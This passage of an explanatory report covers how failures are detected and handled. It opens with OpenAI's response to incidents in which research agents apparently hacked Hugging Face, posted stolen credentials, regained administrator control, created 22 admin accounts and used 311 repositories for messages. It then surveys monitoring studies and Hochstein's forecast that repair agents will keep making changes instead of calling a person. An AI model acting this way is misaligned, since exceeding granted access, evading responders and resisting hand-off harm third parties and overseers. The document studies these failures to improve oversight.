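OpenAI's biggest change to its response process is that staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish that a severe alert is false. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, the people it pages then have another 30 minutes to check whether the alarm is false. On 27 June the test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. The new rule would have called for a pause unless staff could show that the alarm was false,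 provided that the monitor rated the alert as severe enough.

Frequent false alarms would make this rule disruptive. Suppose the monitors raised 20 severe alerts a week and staff could dismiss 90% of them in time. The other two would each stop a training run or test, perhaps unnecessarily. That may be acceptable for a hacking test, but repeated pauses in a large training run would give staff a strong incentive to dismiss alerts too quickly.

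The incident itself led to much longer interruptions. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. By late August it had also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them with its own attacks, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. Some research was slowly restarting under the new controls.

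OpenAI is also developing tools that can stop every run of a given test or type of agent at once, and a system that ends a test if the people it pages don't respond quickly. These safeguards work whatever the model is doing wrong. But a quick way to stop runs helps only once a person or an automatic system triggers it. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs.

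If the new process met both of its 30-minute targets, that decision could come within about an hour of a monitor's finding. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting data from its servers, so a decision after an hour would have come too late to prevent that. They ran their first command on those servers more than 11 hours after the extraction, so the decision would still have prevented most of the attack.

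Stopping the agents does not undo what they have already done. On 19 July, agents found material left behind by earlier agents, which ran on a different model, and used it to regain administrator control. The next day, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disable 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages.

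## Who notices first in large collections of software incidents

The failures described so far became widely known because they went badly, so they are poor evidence of how failures are usually noticed. Most incidents in technology companies' databases never make the news. Researchers have sorted some of these incidents by who or what noticed the problem first. Several of the studies come from Microsoft, which logs every incident in a central database.

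### Monitors and people at Microsoft

A monitor is a program that watches a measurement and opens a ticket when the measurement crosses a limit, for example when more than 4% of the calls to a service fail within an hour. Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues found in *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (2023) that monitors detected 96.7% of the incidents at 306 Microsoft services in 2022.

Monitors open many tickets for minor problems, including some that no engineer ever investigates, while people tend to report only what gets in their way. The 3.3% figure therefore doesn't show what share of serious failures monitors miss. In *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues studied 152 incidents at Microsoft Teams, a chat and meeting service, all of them high-severity. Monitoring had failed in some way in about 36% of them and had worked in 52%. The records did not make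 clear what had happened in the rest.

Monitoring is even weaker for generative AI. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of thousands of incidents from services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to GPT models, with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. The generative AI incidents dated from June 2020 to February 2024.

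| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors detected | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| Share of monitors' reports that were false alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Share of people's reports that were false alarms | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors detected | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

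Leaving out the false alarms hardly changes the comparison. People still detected about 39% of the real incidents in generative AI services and 14% of those elsewhere. The monitors on generative AI services left more incidents for people to find, and a larger share of their reports were false. Moving the alarm thresholds could not have reduced both kinds of mistake, so engineers needed better measurements.

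One reason for the gap is that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. Another is that many of their monitors were adapted from ones designed for other kinds of service. A third is that a model can return a bad answer without raising an error, as happened with OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots. Bad answers and faulty content filters together made up 14.5% of the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, and users often found them first. If the share was similar among all incidents, bad answers could explain only part of the 25-point gap.

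These records end in early 2024, and monitoring may have improved since. In 2026, NeuBird, which sells incident management software, reported from a survey of over 1,000 IT professionals that customers discovered almost 40% of incidents before engineers did. This suggests that the problem persists, although the company has an interest in a high figure and a survey is weaker evidence than a count of tickets.

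Ganatra and colleagues found that incidents reported by customers took about 10.7 times as long to detect as those reported by monitors, and 3.75 times as long to mitigate. Some of this difference may arise because monitors miss the harder failures, so a monitor would not necessarily have found them ten times faster. Reports from monitors are also more useful. They often name the failing service and link to a troubleshooting guide, while users describe the same fault in very different ways, as *TSGuard* (2025) found for AI workloads. The scattered complaints about Claude in 2025 were hard to interpret for a similar reason.

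### Why the monitors missed them

After a serious incident, Microsoft's engineers list the repairs that would help next time. Ganatra and colleagues sorted 579 of these repairs, all related to monitoring. In 40.4% of cases, the needed data existed but nobody had built a monitor to use them. In another 18.1%, the data were missing or inadequate. Existing monitors had the wrong alarm rule in 12.8% of cases, covered too little in 10.0%, and had bugs in 5.9%. The remaining repairs mostly concerned documentation or turned out to be irrelevant.

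About 45% of the new monitors checked for behaviour specific to one service, while 29% were general health checks, such as whether the service was available and how quickly it responded. General checks detect the effects of a failure, so they can catch failures with unforeseen causes, while narrow checks are more likely to catch a repeat of the last incident. Teams add most of their monitors after something has gone wrong, so the monitors' coverage tends to follow past failures.

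Having a monitor was not always enough. About 27% of the incidents in the study led to outages. The proportion was higher where the alarm rule was wrong (41%) than where there was no monitor (26%). In many outages, a monitor had first reported a less severe incident, but the engineers on call had no guide to what the alert meant and did not resolve it in time. OpenAI's staff had a similar problem in June 2026, when they traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue.

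Engineers can often end an incident without repairing its cause. About 40% of the Teams incidents came from bugs in code or configuration, but nearly 80% of the incidents ended without a fix to either. Engineers ended 22.4% by rolling back to an earlier version, the most common remedy, and 21.1% by changing the infrastructure, such as by adding capacity. In the generative AI services, code bugs caused 21.5% of serious incidents, but code fixes ended only 7.6%. This is good evidence for having general fallbacks ready, though somebody or something still has to notice the fault before they can be used.

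### Errors that the software had already reported

Sometimes the failing program itself gives the first warning. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. They randomly sampled 198 severe failures from the systems' public bug trackers, read the discussions, logs and code, and reproduced 73. They classed 48 of the 198 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data.

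In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software explicitly signalled an error that need not have been fatal, then handled it incorrectly. The same was true of only 25% of the other failures. These percentages imply that about 82 of the 198 failures involved mishandled errors, and that more than half of those were catastrophic, compared with only four of the remaining 116 or so.

Most of the mistakes were simple. An error handler is the code that runs when another part of a program reports an error. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the handler did nothing or only wrote to a log, shut everything down in response to too many kinds of error, or was unfinished and contained a note such as "TODO". One such unfinished handler contributed to the failure of a 4,000-machine cluster. In another 23%, any test that ran the faulty part of the handler would have exposed the mistake.

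The other 34%, or about 16 failures, came from situations that the developers had not anticipated. In one, a computer was reading files from HDFS, which keeps several copies of each block of data, and the computer's faulty memory made good copies look corrupt. It reported one copy as damaged, tried the next, and reported that too. HDFS accepted the reports without checking the copies and marked the block as lost for everyone. This happened to almost every block the computer read. The developers had prepared for damaged data, but not for one machine that wrongly reported damage everywhere. A rule that HDFS must check a copy before treating it as damaged would have prevented the loss, whatever had caused the false reports.

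Developers can also be wrong about what is impossible. Yuan and colleagues found an empty error handler in HBase with the comment "Will never happen". The error could happen if a number grew too large for the space reserved for it, and ignoring the error could have destroyed data.

Of the 198 failures, 76% produced an explicit error message, but people could easily overlook it. Even when the researchers reproduced failures with as little activity as possible, the median failure generated 824 log messages. They therefore wrote a program, Aspirator, that looks for the simplest error-handling mistakes before the software runs. It would have caught the bugs behind about a third of the catastrophic failures in the four systems written in Java. In nine systems, it found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, along with 115 false alarms. With a check like this, developers only need to make sure that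 the program responds sensibly to an error, without predicting which error will occur.

### How many of the incidents were new

Yuan and colleagues' 16 complex cases are the closest these studies come to a count of unanticipated failures. Other researchers have instead measured how often an incident resembles an earlier one.

*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) covers a year of incidents at the Microsoft service that delivers email. Experienced engineers had assigned each of the 653 incidents to a category of root cause. In 163 cases (25%), the category was new. Of the recurring incidents, 93.8% reappeared within 20 days.

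The 25% could be too high or too low. If the researchers started the year with an empty list, a familiar problem would have counted as new the first time it appeared. But some categories are very broad, such as "code regression", which covers 15 incidents in which new code broke something. Many of those may have been different bugs that nobody had seen before.

Comparing the text of incident reports avoids fixed categories but requires a cut-off for similarity. In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024), 18.8% of incidents had a highly relevant precedent, with a score above 0.8, and 10.7% had none that reached 0.2. The share of incidents counted as new therefore ranges from about 11% with a cut-off of 0.2 to about 81% with a cut-off of 0.8.

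New incidents are not necessarily worse than repeated ones. *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps* (2022) used word overlap to identify repeats among more than 2,000 investigations of severe incidents. Repeated and new incidents were about equally severe and took about equally long to resolve. This is somewhat surprising, since engineers should have learned from the earlier incident, but word overlap is a crude measure and may have put some incidents in the wrong group.

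None of these methods can distinguish a failure that nobody had conceived of from one that was known elsewhere, or discussed but never tested. An incident that is the first of its kind in a database may already be familiar to the engineers, and one whose report shares most of its wording with an earlier report may have a cause that nobody suspected. The studies show that new and repeated incidents are both common, but not what share of failures were unanticipated.

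### Safeguards and repairs that cause outages

In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017), Lorin Hochstein proposed that once a system is sufficiently reliable, most of its major incidents will involve either a person's attempt to deal with a minor incident or unexpected behaviour by a part of the system that was meant to improve reliability.

He gave three examples from Amazon's cloud service. In 2017 an engineer's attempt to debug a slow billing system led to a major storage outage. In 2015 healthy storage servers took themselves out of service, following a procedure presumably designed to tolerate faults. In 2012 the cause was a memory leak in a program that monitored server health. Cloudflare's killswitch and the operators who cut the cooling water at Three Mile Island also fit the pattern.

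Anyone can find a few examples that fit a theory, so larger samples are more useful. Yuan and colleagues provide the best support. They found that error handlers, which exist to improve reliability, had a role in 92% of the catastrophic failures they studied. They also cite an older study of failures in IBM's MVS operating system from 1986 to 1989, in which incorrect error recovery caused 21% of all failures and 36% of high-impact ones. In both studies, faulty safeguards were more common among the worst failures, although they did not cause most of them in the IBM study.

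Other databases are harder to use as a test. Bugs in error handling were the root cause of only 6.3% of serious incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yuan and colleagues, because they followed each failure from the first fault to the final harm, while the Microsoft study assigned each incident to one main category. If a worn-out processor caused an error and a faulty handler turned it into an outage, the Microsoft study might have listed only the processor. The Teams study sorted its incidents in a similar way, so it can't confirm or refute Yuan and colleagues' finding either.

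Even if the conjecture is true, safeguards may still do more good than harm. Suppose a system has 1,000 faults a year, each of which would cause an outage if nothing stopped it. A safeguard deals with 990 of them, mishandles nine and misses one. Nine of the ten outage reports will involve the safeguard, but there would have been 1,000 outages without it.

The same problem affects attempted repairs, because engineers routinely intervene in minor incidents and successful repairs rarely get a public report. To find out how risky repairs are, a company would have to record all of them and calculate what share made things worse. Amazon's three reports cannot provide that figure, and neither can the Microsoft studies, which record what ended each incident but not how many repairs backfired.

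The conjecture is still a useful warning about where to test. Engineers may run a safeguard's code only in emergencies, so its mistakes can stay hidden for years, as the error behind Cloudflare's killswitch did. A safeguard may also be able to shut down or change many machines at once. In an interview for InfoQ's *Failure As a Means to Build Resilient Software Systems*, Hochstein and the host discussed how adding reliability to a system can also add complexity, and with it new ways to fail.

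### AI agents as first responders

The next safeguard of this kind may be an AI agent that responds to alerts. Boris Tane, who founded a company to build such systems, argues that agents should investigate every alert, repair what they can, and call a person only when they meet a new kind of problem. This approach depends on the agent recognising that a problem is new.

Early diagnostic tools worked better on familiar incidents. Chen, Xie and colleagues built a tool in 2023 that used GPT-4 to predict the root causes of incidents in an email service, and it could label an incident as unlike any it had been shown. It scored 0.766 out of 1 when every incident counted equally and 0.533 when every category counted equally. The second score gives rare categories more weight, so the drop suggests that the tool had more trouble with them. Models have improved enormously since then, and current ones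 would probably do much better. But a model that is better at diagnosis might still attempt repairs too readily.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects AI agents to resolve many incidents and to have permission to change live systems to do so. He worries that when they eventually meet an incident they cannot solve, they may keep trying repairs that make it worse instead of calling a person. The engineers who finally step in would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, perhaps while the agents were still making changes.

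This is a forecast, but it is more plausible because the agents that attacked Hugging Face seldom gave up. A company could reduce the risk by limiting how many changes an agent can make without a person's approval, much like the circuit breaker Cloudflare planned for deletions. During an outage, though, interrupting a successful repair could be harmful.

### The successes that nobody records

All these studies depend on what someone decided to write down. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out the many errors that programs caught and handled correctly. Their 92% is therefore the share of catastrophic failures that involved a mishandled error, and it doesn't measure how often error handling fails. Ghosh and colleagues excluded about 35% of the Teams incidents because their post-mortems were incomplete. If engineers wrote fuller reports about the more interesting or damaging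 cases, the incidents they kept were not typical even of serious ones.

Public records are even more selective. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compared the failures that companies announced on their status pages with those that users reported to an independent website. The two sources overlapped somewhat on major failures, with two of four major incidents at Amazon's cloud service appearing in both, but they overlapped little on failures overall. Users and operators may disagree about what counts as a failure, so a study using only one source would miss much of what the other recorded.

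Near misses are especially easy to overlook. Aviation's official definition of a near miss, according to Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business, covers any event short of an accident that affected, or could have affected, the safety of an aircraft's operation. Software companies have less reason to investigate such events. In *You're missing your near misses* (2025), Hochstein observes that incidents receive attention in proportion to their severity. If a faulty update reaches only machines that are switched off, there may be no incident, even though the same update could have caused an outage an hour later.

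Encouraging people to report near misses helps, but it makes trends harder to interpret. The number of near misses in a NASA database of confidential reports more than doubled in a decade. Shostack + Friends' *Airline Close Calls* quotes a New York Times article, which reported that it was unclear whether flying had become more dangerous or people had reported more. A company that starts to take near misses seriously may likewise appear to become less safe.

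These gaps distort comparisons between strategies, because some successes leave more evidence than others. Monitors open a ticket each time they raise an alarm, while caution often leaves no trace. If a car slows down near a pedestrian who then steps into the road, there is no collision and nobody files a report. A program that rejects a bad file and keeps the old one may leave only a line in a log. When a system stops because it is uncertain, people notice the delay but usually cannot tell whether continuing would have caused harm. Incident records therefore tend to overstate the value of monitoring and understate the value of caution.

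The records also make it hard to judge defence in depth. When a second layer catches a failure that the first one missed, users see no problem, and engineers may never investigate why the first layer missed it. They then overestimate how well the first layer works, and they lack the figures to work out how often both layers miss the same failure.

Companies can correct some of this by logging every time a safeguard acts, whether or not harm follows. Waymo's filing on the San Francisco blackout was more informative than most incident reports because it included the 7,000 dark signals its cars crossed as well as the long stops. Engineers can also plant faults, as researchers do in blind audits of AI models, so they can compare the number found with a known total, though planted faults are never complete surprises.
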